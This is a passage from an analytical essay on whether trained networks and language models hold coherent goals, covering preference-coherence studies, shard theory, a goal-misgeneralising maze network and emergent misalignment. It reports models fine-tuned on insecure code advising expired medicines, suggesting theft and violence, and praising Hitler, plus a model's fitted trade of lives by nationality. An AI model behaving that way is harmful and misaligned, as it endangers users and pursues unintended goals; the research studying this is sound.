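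They also treat a model as indifferent between two outcomes if it answers "A" whichever outcome "A" stands for. GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 preference, and this made the utility functions fit much better.

The rankings were also fairly stable across wordings. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, typing errors, and different question phrasings and option labels. They changed little when the question followed a long passage of unrelated software work. But all of these tests kept the forced-choice format, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers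 elicited them. For example, Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices between outcomes affecting different numbers of people that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny any such preference when asked outright. The estimate also shows that a consistent ranking can be objectionable.

The experiment most relevant to steady pursuit offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a delayed sum is proportional to 1/(1 + k × delay). Larger models fitted such curves better. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the models give considerable weight to the distant future.

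Hyperbolic discounting can also undermine long-term plans. Suppose k is 0.1 per month. An agent would take $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, because the delayed sum is worth only about $958 to it. If both payments were two years further away, they would be worth about $294 and $319, so the agent would plan to wait for the larger one. Two years later, if it applied the same curve again, it would take the $1,000 instead. The experiment covered only single choices made now, so it did not test whether models reverse their plans like this.

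### Testing preferences with ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that ranking fixed outcomes consistently is too easy a test. An agent that prefers A to B should also, except in unusual cases, prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle.

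A poorly made ladder could make a coherent model look incoherent, so another model, GPT-5.5, checked each ladder. A ladder passed if GPT-5.5 chose the better of two steps at least 95% of the time, put all seven steps in the intended order, and found no strong evidence that most of the steps changed something other than the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

The researchers then compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 outcomes from outside it, asking each question 20 times. Suppose that a ladder runs from a deep recession to a very mild one. As the recession becomes milder, a coherent model should choose it over a given alternative at least as often as before. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate the rule with two curves:

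| Step of the ladder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Failing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 48% | 75% | 90% |

The failing curve dips once, at step 5. Strict monotonicity, the main measure, is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that never dip.

Across 16 model configurations, the average was 59.5%. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better version about 97% of the time. But when they compared those steps with other outcomes, their choices often did not reflect which version was better. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

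They tested six models with and without reasoning, which means working through a problem in text before answering. The trend columns show how often a statistical test found that the model chose the ladder outcome more often at higher steps.

| Model | Curves without dips, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Curves with an upward trend, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
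| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning made a large difference in the three GPT-5.4 models. Nano, the smallest, did better with reasoning than the full-sized GPT-5.4 did without it. The effect was much smaller in Opus and Nemotron, and GLM did worse with reasoning.

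#### How much the strict test proves

A curve fails strict monotonicity whether its dip is small or large. If each of the six moves up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the reported average. A model can also have many failing curves but very few cycles, because a dip doesn't necessarily create a cycle. If a model chooses a mild recession over the alternative 85% of the time and a slightly worse recession over the same alternative 90% of the time, the curve fails, but the model still usually prefers both to the alternative.

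Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the objection and added two measures. The first, how closely a curve that never changes direction can fit the data, averaged 0.932 out of 1. The second, the trend test, showed a reliable rise in 77.2% of curves. The step also predicted a model's held-back answers for about 95% of ladders. The researchers conclude that models do respond to improvements but fail to preserve their full order.

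These results show that the models were not answering at random, but they don't show how serious the failures are. We would expect the close fit if most dips were small. The size of the dips matters more for trust than their number, because an agent that chooses a better outcome slightly less often is much more predictable than one that reverses its preference.

A model can also pass the strict test with a flat curve, by choosing the ladder outcome every time at all seven steps, whether or not the step changes. This is reasonable when the alternative is much worse than any step, but it makes the scores harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict score and, on average, notably flat curves. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with an upward trend, so some of its benefit may come from making answers more decisive and curves flatter.

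Scores also varied by subject. When models answered without reasoning, scores averaged 38% for personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data, which would explain why they do worst on contested subjects. But there were only three ladders on personal freedom, one on religion and four on life and species, so the differences could come from a few unusual ladders.

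### Whether coherence grows with capability

The two studies' results differ on whether larger models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found more coherent preferences in larger models, whereas in the ladder test GPT-5.4 scored below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

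Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) provide later evidence in *AI Revealed Preferences* that coherence increases with scale. They gave 20 models pairs of questions or tasks and required each model to carry out the one it chose. On the questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67.

That trend depends partly on what counts as incoherence. Some weaker models strongly favoured either the first or the second option because of its position, and this bias can itself produce cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation (−0.43) was no longer statistically significant. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 after similar exclusions. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they consider cycles incoherent whatever their cause, while Mazeika and colleagues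 would treat much of the bias as indifference.

Both approaches have some merit. A model that always picks the first of two equally good options has no conflict to resolve, but if it still picks the first when the options differ greatly, its choice doesn't depend on their content. There is fairly good evidence that more capable models give fewer cyclic answers, but no comparable evidence yet that their preferences extend more reliably to improved versions of the same outcome.

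### What a fitted utility function establishes

Ajayi and colleagues cite a broader philosophical objection that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Rohin Shah made a similar argument against inferring goals from coherence. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* restates Shah's argument using the example of a creature that only twitches. Some utility function scores its exact sequence of twitches highest, so the creature maximises that function perfectly. AI Impacts also argues in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of an AI's behaviour is compatible with coherence, because a utility function could rate that history above all others.

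Representation theorems prove that preferences that meet certain conditions can be represented by a utility function. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that we cannot use these theorems to determine what an agent's utilities really are.

The objection is strongest when the person fitting the function can choose what counts as an outcome. No behaviour can contradict the function if every history is its own outcome, but many patterns of choice contradict it if the list of outcomes is fixed. Ten outcomes give 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million of these, or about one in ten million, are rankings without ties. A model that chose at random would almost never produce one, so the low cycle rates and accurate predictions are some evidence about models.

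These results do not show that the model has values, because the alphabetical program would also produce no cycles, and a utility function would predict its held-back choices perfectly. To exclude such rules, researchers need to test whether the ranking extends to cases not used to fit it. Rewording the outcomes would expose the alphabetical program. The ladders would too, because a better outcome need not come earlier in the alphabet. This is the main strength of the ladder test, whatever the problems with its scoring. But a program that scored only how pleasant each description sounded might pass both tests.

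A stronger reply would show that the ranking predicts what an agent does when nobody asks it to compare outcomes. The forum response *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. For language models, the evidence of such a connection is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. These questions are still about preferences, though they are less constrained.

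Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models' preferences affect their effort. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate text, for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to vary the quality of their work, since judges preferred the version written with a direct appeal for effort 76.8% of the time. A model can therefore have a coherent ranking that does not motivate it to work harder.

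*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) looked for trade-offs instead. Models played a game in which the highest-scoring choice would also trigger a consequence such as shutdown or deletion, at an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, a lower-scoring choice earned the model free time. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and consequence (10.4%) showed what the paper counted as coherent preferences, and 26 (54.2%) showed no detectable trade-off. The second figure is weak evidence of incoherence, because a model that always takes the points may rank them above everything else on offer or treat the threat as part of the game.

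### What choices leave out about mechanisms

The cycle rate, the fitted utility function and the ladder test are all based on a model's answers, not on the mechanisms that produce them. They could not distinguish the torn doctor from a colleague who follows a single rule about when to go in. Inconsistent answers don't establish that a model has conflicting drives either, because its answers may vary between attempts for other reasons, such as randomness in text generation.

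Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activity, to estimate the utility of each outcome. The probes were more accurate in larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about how the model ranks the outcomes, but the model might not use that information when it chooses, and the information might come from many mechanisms.

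In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such information affects choices. They trained a probe on Gemma-3-27B's choices between tasks, then took the pattern it had found and strengthened it in the text of one task while weakening it in the text of the other. The probability that the model chose a given task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the direction and strength of the change. The same pattern influenced choices when a prompt gave the model a different persona. Under an evil persona, the probe scored harmful tasks higher than benign ones, the reverse of its usual scoring.

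This is good evidence that a shared internal signal can control choices in this model, even when its preferences differ. But the signal could combine several influences, as several drives can produce one consistent ranking. To find out whether the signal has a single source, researchers would have to trace what sets its value for each task, much as Dahiya and Blondin traced the attention heads that made a model repeat the wrong name.

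## Whether competing mechanisms are competing goals

Two mechanisms can compete inside a network without being two goals. The third premise is that the mechanisms that compete in training carry an agent's goals. That depends on whether the mechanisms are rival methods, rival dispositions or rival drives.

Rival methods compute the same answer in different ways, as when someone has memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 but can also work it out by adding sevens. Rival dispositions produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in new situations. If a dog has always eaten from a blue bowl in the kitchen and its owner moves the bowl to the hall, the dog might go to the kitchen or to the bowl. Rival drives push towards different outcomes in a single decision. The forum post *Broad Picture of Human Values* gives the example of someone who likes lollipops but also wants to be healthy and attractive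 and to avoid dentists.

| Relation | Behaviour in training | Behaviour in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| Rival methods | The same | The same wherever both methods work; elsewhere at least one gives wrong answers |
| Rival dispositions | The same | Each leads to a different kind of outcome |
| Rival drives | May already differ | Each pushes towards a different outcome in the same decision |

Competing dispositions can become competing drives if the new situation activates both, as when a dog sets off for the kitchen and then turns back.

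### Where grokking belongs

The memorising and generalising circuits for modular addition are rival methods for answering the training sums. They also resemble rival dispositions, because they give different answers to unseen sums. This resemblance makes grokking interesting to people who study goals, since an agent's training data may also fit several possible goals.

The resemblance is incomplete because the memorising circuit does not dispose the network towards any particular outcome. Its wrong answers have nothing in common, and it might give 17 for one unseen sum and 84 for the next.

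The two circuits in a semi-grokked network favour different answers to an unseen sum, but neither is a drive, because neither consistently pushes towards one kind of outcome. The attention heads that Dahiya and Blondin found in an early language model are closer to being drives, because they consistently push towards repeating a name. However, they can do so only by changing the next word.

A network that only adds could hardly have shown goals. Its output is a single number, so it has no opportunity to bring about one outcome by different means. Grokking therefore doesn't test whether goals can compete as circuits do.

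Even where rival dispositions exist, people disagree about whether they amount to goals. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all such dots are flies, either aim would feed the frog equally well, so natural selection could not favour one over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog need not have a precise inner aim at all. Under their view, which they call goal reductionism, people attribute a goal to a system to summarise its behaviour. They reject goal realism, which treats the goal as a real inner thing that explains the behaviour.

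On the reductionist view, there may be no fact about which of two goals an agent has until it faces a situation where they would lead to different actions. There can still be a fact about which mechanisms the agent contains and how each would respond in that situation.

### How drives combine

An agent with several drives can be coherent or incoherent, depending on how the drives combine. Suppose three drives, A, B and C, score three options.

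| Option | Drive A | Drive B | Drive C | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.9 |

Suppose first that the agent compares two options at a time and chooses the one that more drives score higher. Y beats X because B and C score it higher. Z beats Y because A and C score it higher, and X beats Z because A and B score it higher. The agent's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each drive ranks the options consistently.

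Now suppose the agent adds the scores instead, with weights of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. X gets 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3, and the same calculation gives 1.9 for Z and 1.8 for Y. The ranking is X, then Z, then Y, with no cycle. Only the rule for combining the scores has changed, so B and C still score Y above X.

Economists have studied this problem in people and committees. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used experimental evidence and theoretical arguments to suggest that no utility function can even approximately describe many people's economic preferences, because those preferences contain cycles. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along several dimensions, majority preferences generally cycle so widely that a chain of votes can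 lead from almost any option to almost any other. An agent that combined its drives by majority vote could end up choosing almost anything, depending on the order in which it encountered its options.

Two drives are enough to produce a cycle under some rules. For example, an agent might choose the more reliable of two plans, but choose the cheaper one if their reliability differs by one point or less.

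| Plan | Reliability | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 1 |

The agent picks P over Q and Q over R, because the plans in each pair are about equally reliable and the first is cheaper. But it picks R over P, because R is much more reliable. These preferences form a cycle, which an agent with two hundred drives and fixed weights would not have. Counting an agent's drives therefore reveals little about how coherent it is.

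#### What the toy theory implies

The simulation by Varma and colleagues takes a weighted sum of the two circuits' outputs, as in the example. If the weights are fixed and each circuit's score for an option depends only on that option, every option gets a single number, and ranking options by that number cannot produce a cycle. Taken literally, the toy theory predicts that a network with many surviving circuits would still rank its options consistently. This weakens the case for inferring incoherent agents from unfinished circuit competition.

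The result holds only while the weights stay the same. Suppose that the options on offer affect how active each drive is:

| Choice | Weights for A, B and C | Scores | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | X 1.9, Y 2.3 | Y |
| Y or Z | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | Y 1.9, Z 2.3 | Z |
| X or Z | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | X 2.3, Z 1.9 | X |

The agent adds its scores every time, but the cycle returns. Real networks could well behave like this, because one part of the input can change how strongly a mechanism responds to another part, and later layers can alter what earlier ones contribute. Varma and colleagues did not intend their simulation to describe a real network.

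Adding can also fail when an agent acts in many small steps. If one drive favours moving north towards one destination and another equally favours moving east towards a second, their sum points north-east. Each step follows a consistent ranking of directions, but the agent reaches neither destination. To tell whether a mixture of mechanisms would make an agent incoherent, we would need to know what the mechanisms score (single moves, whole plans or outcomes) and whether their weights depend on context.

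### Shard theory

Shard theory is the fullest attempt to connect learned mechanisms with drives. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, attributes the theory to Quintin Pope and Alex Turner and explains it through human learning. Seeing a friend smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to that moment, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Repeated experiences like this create an influence on later decisions in similar situations. Pope and Turner call this influence a shard.

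The forum post *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* breaks the theory into parts that readers can accept or reject separately. It defines a shard as, roughly, a set of computations that helped bring about one type of reward in the past and that become active in contexts like those where training reinforced them. This makes a shard very close to a drive, because the definition includes minor appetites. For example, a person can have a doughnut shard without counting doughnuts among their values.

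When an agent can predict the consequences of its actions, an active shard makes the agent more likely to choose plans it expects to lead to that shard's kind of outcome. Shard theorists call this "bidding". Reinforcement learning should then gradually reduce some kinds of inconsistency. An agent that keeps abandoning one plan for another gets less of everything, so training favours combinations of shards that support a stable plan.

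*Disentangling Shard Theory* also describes a more speculative last stage. A reflective agent might notice that its shards conflict, and the shards might settle on a compromise that gives each an influence in proportion to its chance of winning an open contest. This compromise, known as a values handshake, would produce an agent that maximises one utility function. In the example with X, Y and Z, this would be like permanently fixing the weights at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent would become coherent without losing any of its drives, so a single stable set of goals need not mean that one mechanism has displaced the rest.

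#### Agentic shards

Another thesis of shard theory is that relatively agentic shards eventually gain control. An agentic shard supports planning towards a specific goal in many contexts, unlike a reflex set off by one cue. It can weaken other shards by leading the agent away from the situations that activate them. For example, someone who wants to concentrate might leave their phone at home. The habit of checking the phone then can't produce a reward, so learning stops reinforcing it.

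The closest link between shard theory and circuit competition is that a shard that rarely influences behaviour would receive little reinforcement, much like the trailing circuit in the Markov-chain experiments. But the addition and Markov-chain networks had no influence over their training data, whereas an agent's behaviour affects which situations it encounters. If agentic shards gain control by selecting those situations, their success would depend on foresight, which the toy experiments do not test, and would have little to do with how efficiently a circuit uses its weights.

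The theory is weakest in explaining how simple shards become agentic. Pope and Turner's original account treats most shards as optimisers only in the limited sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is one, but some later shards plan ahead and bargain with one another. Critics, including Ngo, argue that the theory leaves out the important step between the two. It was already unclear how a collection of crude heuristics becomes a rational agent, and describing the later shards as small rational agents only raises the same question about each shard. Turner has accepted that a substantial gap remains. Ngo proposes a hierarchy in which simple heuristics combine into increasingly goal-directed parts, but this too lacks a worked-out mechanism.

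The theory is also hard to test. *Disentangling Shard Theory* points out that training can strengthen a useless action that happened to come just before a reward. By definition this action belongs to no shard, so a trained agent will contain learned computations that the theory doesn't cover. The post describes shard theory mainly as a way of thinking about training that doesn't yet give precise predictions about trained agents, and reports that Turner himself thinks the word "theory" may have been a mistake.

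#### A machine-learning reading

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, has tried to restate shard theory as a claim about networks. On his reading, a shard is a fairly independent subnetwork that produces a behaviour rewarded in the past, and it becomes more active the more the current situation resembles the ones in which that behaviour was rewarded. Shards would compete in the sense that their outputs pass through a function such as softmax, which turns logits into probabilities and so raises the probability of one action at the expense of others.

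Millidge also describes two ways in which the claim could be false. A network might work mostly by classifying the situation at the input and then producing the one action that fits. The competition would then be between interpretations of the situation rather than between pushes towards different outcomes. Or every reward might slightly change the whole network, leaving no separable parts to compete. He found evidence on both sides. In image-recognition networks, simple detectors feed into complex ones through dense connections, while researchers have isolated more independent circuits in language models. Almost no one had studied the internals of large networks trained by reinforcement learning, where shards should be easiest to find.

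These alternatives matter for the third premise because all three designs could produce the same behavior. A dog that turns back from the kitchen may have two active drives, or it may have changed its mind about where its dinner is. We are unlikely to distinguish the designs without an experiment that changes one internal part and leaves the rest alone.

### A maze network with two destinations

The maze experiments are the clearest small example of rival dispositions in a trained network. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. In one version, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they later put it elsewhere, the network ignored it and went to the corner. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent but pursues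 an outcome its developers did not intend.

In another version, the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, and the size of the region differed between networks. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a study that Turner proposed and supervised. In this network's training, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. The network has 3.5 million weights, and at each step it receives a picture of the maze and chooses one of four directions or stays where it is.

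#### What the network does

When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network went to it in some mazes and towards the corner in others. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They predicted what it would do in each maze from three distances, which were the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time, with more than a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". The network was generally less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was further away.

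Walls usually make the straight-line distance to the cheese irrelevant to how long a route takes, so an agent whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would count steps. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing the cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, much as shard theory would predict. But removing the straight-line distance from the predictions lowered their accuracy only to 81.7%, and the researchers were more cautious about its influence than about the influence of the number of steps.

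#### What happens inside it

About halfway through the network, its internal activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Eleven of these channels seemed to mark where the cheese was. The researchers tested this by replacing the activity of these channels with activity recorded in other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore influence behaviour mostly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

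When the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, in one of the cheese channels, the network often went to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, which suggests that the network has other cheese-tracking mechanisms that the researchers did not find.

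They also built two activity patterns that changed how likely the network was to head for each destination. The first was the difference in activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this pattern made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. The second came from comparing the original maze with a copy in which the open path reached further up at the top right. Adding this pattern made the network more likely to go to the corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects. This is some evidence that two partly separate influences act on the same decision, but it is incomplete because adding the cheese pattern did not strengthen cheese-seeking and subtracting the corner pattern did not weaken corner-seeking.

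#### Why this is closer to a conflict of goals

The maze network's behaviour has a common result, unlike a memorising circuit's errors. It reaches the cheese or heads for the corner in thousands of mazes that require different sequences of moves. The two destinations nearly coincided in training but not afterwards, so going to the cheese and going to the corner are rival dispositions. Distances in the maze affect which disposition is stronger, and changing one part of the network's activity changes which destination it heads for. In a few mazes it reached neither place, which we might see if both dispositions influenced each step.

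However, the simpler rule "go to the cheese if it is close, and otherwise go to the top right" would account for much of the same behaviour without any conflict. The experiment with the two patterns counts against this explanation, but not decisively. Subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, so it may have removed the network's information about the cheese rather than weakened its tendency to seek it. That would fit Millidge's suggestion that the competition is between interpretations of the input.

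The study also did not show that one disposition had gained influence at the other's expense during training, because Mini and colleagues examined finished networks. The best clue about training comes from comparing networks trained with different cheese regions. Networks trained with the cheese in the corner square or the 2 × 2 block did not pursue it outside the top-right area, but those trained with a 3 × 3 or larger block sometimes did. With a larger region, the cheese and the corner are in different places in more of the training mazes, so the training data separate the two dispositions better.

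Even so, in all thirteen networks with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, the network was less likely to go to cheese further from the corner, after controlling for the cheese's distance from the fork. The disposition to go to the corner may have survived in all of them. Alternatively, the networks may have been worse at recognising cheese in places where it had never appeared during training, which would produce the same pattern without a second drive.

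The maze network is also far from a capable agent. The definition of having a goal requires an agent to use whatever means are available, and the network barely meets it because it can take many routes to a place but can only walk. It cannot ask for help, remove a wall or prepare for a later maze. In training, each attempt ended when the network reached the cheese, and it never had to give up one reward for another. The study does not show that the network predicts the results of its choice or detects a conflict between the two destinations.

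*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used a similar task with a more capable system, a language model moving through a grid towards a goal square. The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned before acting, the information in its activity shifted from the layout of the grid towards the next move. The researchers did not look for two dispositions that had competed in training, and they note that there is still no established way to determine an agent's goals.

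### Whether winning mechanisms carry goals

The best argument for the third premise is that training has no separate procedure for goals. If something in the weights makes an agent tend towards an outcome, gradient descent created it and can weaken it, just as it can an addition circuit. The factors that determine which circuit prevails, such as learning speed and the weight penalty, could then also determine which of several equally rewarded goals prevails. Goal reductionism makes this argument easier to accept. If having a goal is only a matter of behaving in certain ways, two sets of heuristics that lead to different outcomes are already rival goals, and nobody needs to find a further inner object.

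This shows that mechanisms that carry goals could compete. But the toy experiments would support conclusions about goals only if the mechanisms that compete usually carry goals, and most of the known examples are rival methods. An agent's goals may depend on different mechanisms with different rivals.

Belrose and Pope make a strong argument against the premise, and it applies even when a mechanism looks like an objective. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system contains an explicit objective, but its behaviour need not amount to minimising lawsuits. With N = 10, it would usually pick an ordinary plan, and its behaviour would depend mostly on the language model. With an enormous N, it would probably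 pick a plan that exploits the classifier's errors, such as one in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The selection process would not particularly favour hacking or blackmail to prevent lawsuits, because those plans would not best match what the classifier had learned to associate with low risk.

Belrose and Pope conclude that a system can do a lot of internal search without coherently pursuing its internal objective. If so, identifying the mechanism that won would not be enough to identify the agent's goal. But the example depends on a classifier that learned from past medical plans and never from the results of the system's own choices. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on real outcomes would get feedback when a plan scored well on its internal evaluation but worked badly, which could bring the evaluation and the behaviour closer together.

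They also doubt that training would produce a network with a separate "goal slot" that could be changed without altering the rest. They cite Millidge's argument that full separation is wasteful, because the network would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it was needed for another. The maze network falls between full separation and none. Researchers could redirect it by changing one number, as if it had a goal slot, but mostly towards places near the route it already tended to take.

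Language-model agents raise another difficulty because much of what they pursue comes from their instructions. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) studied models during multi-step coding tasks and identified "goal heads", attention heads that help to encode the current sub-goal. The models repeatedly reread the task, compared it with the work done so far and used the difference to produce the next piece of code, rather than carrying a lasting sub-goal forward. If a user replaces "find the cheapest flight" with "find the quickest flight", an agent with the same weights can pursue the new goal without any circuit displacing another.

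Instructions are often vague and sometimes conflict, so they leave some decisions to the agent. An agent told to find a flight still has to decide whether to mention a cheaper train or to ask before paying, and the dispositions that training left in its weights can affect those decisions. The researchers could also use the goal heads' output to describe the intentions of a misaligned model, so these heads may carry some information about tendencies that do not come from the user. The premise is more plausible for these background tendencies than for the tasks an agent gets from its prompt.

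The maze would be a good place to test the premise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt it with a procedure that puts the cheese on a random square with a chosen probability and otherwise in a corner. Researchers could train networks at several of these probabilities and measure, at checkpoints during training, how strongly the cheese and the corner each influence behaviour. They could then slow the updates to the cheese-tracking mechanism, as Gibson and colleagues did with part of the induction head. If a network that would otherwise have learned to seek the cheese went to the corner instead, even in new mazes that required different routes, that would be good evidence that circuit competition can determine something close to a goal.

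## How training selects value-like dispositions in language models

The maze network learned two dispositions because its training data fitted both. The same can happen in a language model. A model trained to give bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice about money, or to be harmful in general. A model trained to pass coding tests could learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever earns a high score. Researchers have measured which of these dispositions training strengthens, but they have rarely identified the circuits behind them.

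### From insecure code to broad misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues took a language model that had already been through safety training and trained it further to write code with security flaws. To their surprise, it also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Training on risky financial advice or bad medical advice has similar effects. Harmless training data can also change a model's behaviour broadly. A model trained to give birds their 19th-century names also expressed 19th-century opinions about women.

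In emergent misalignment, as in grokking, a narrow solution (here, writing insecure code) and a general one (behaving harmfully) both fit the training examples, and they differ only on other inputs. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that training reaches the general solution much more easily, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. This finding is the closest parallel to circuit efficiency in research on dispositions. But a toy network has to build its general circuit from scratch, whereas fine-tuning may only need to strengthen a harmful disposition that pretraining already created.

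Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different course of training would lead to a narrower solution. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate changed during training. In some runs it fell smoothly, in some it restarted, and in others it rose and fell in cycles. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well as the other but behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest difference in behavior shrank steadily as they collected more answers, so much of it was probably noise.

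We would expect this if the general solution wins whatever route training takes. But it is weak evidence because it comes from one model and one dataset, and the schedules may have been too similar to produce different solutions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions that all happened to be broadly misaligned.

Other results from the study fit the toy picture less well. In most runs, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, whereas in grokking the general solution takes over long after the network has fitted its training data. Misalignment also varied between questions, with harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in later scores, so what the model had already learned partly determined where the harm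 appeared.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but even the popular ones caused some. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken earlier safety training as well as strengthen a harmful disposition. If so, part of emergent misalignment is forgetting, which can happen without competition between rival solutions.

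#### How easily the effect reverses

If two dispositions compete, training on good examples should be able to restore the one that lost, much as further training on a small dataset can bring back memorisation in a toy network. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the alternating sequence starting with safe advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions at intervals, 50 times each, and counted the answers that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

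The model became misaligned, as in earlier studies. At first, it seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and then to resist a second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made their lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. The model may have learned from the difference in length as well as, or instead of, quality.

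Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change that earlier work had found, a sharp turn in the direction of the weight updates when misalignment appears. They saw this turn in the first round of training but not in later rounds, even though behaviour changed in those too. A sudden internal change is therefore not a reliable sign that one disposition has replaced another. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but their results cast doubt on claims about how quickly it reverses.

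#### Broad and narrow generalisation

Good dispositions can generalise beyond the training, just as bad ones can. OpenAI found that using reinforcement learning to train beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved scores on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including tests in areas the training didn't cover.

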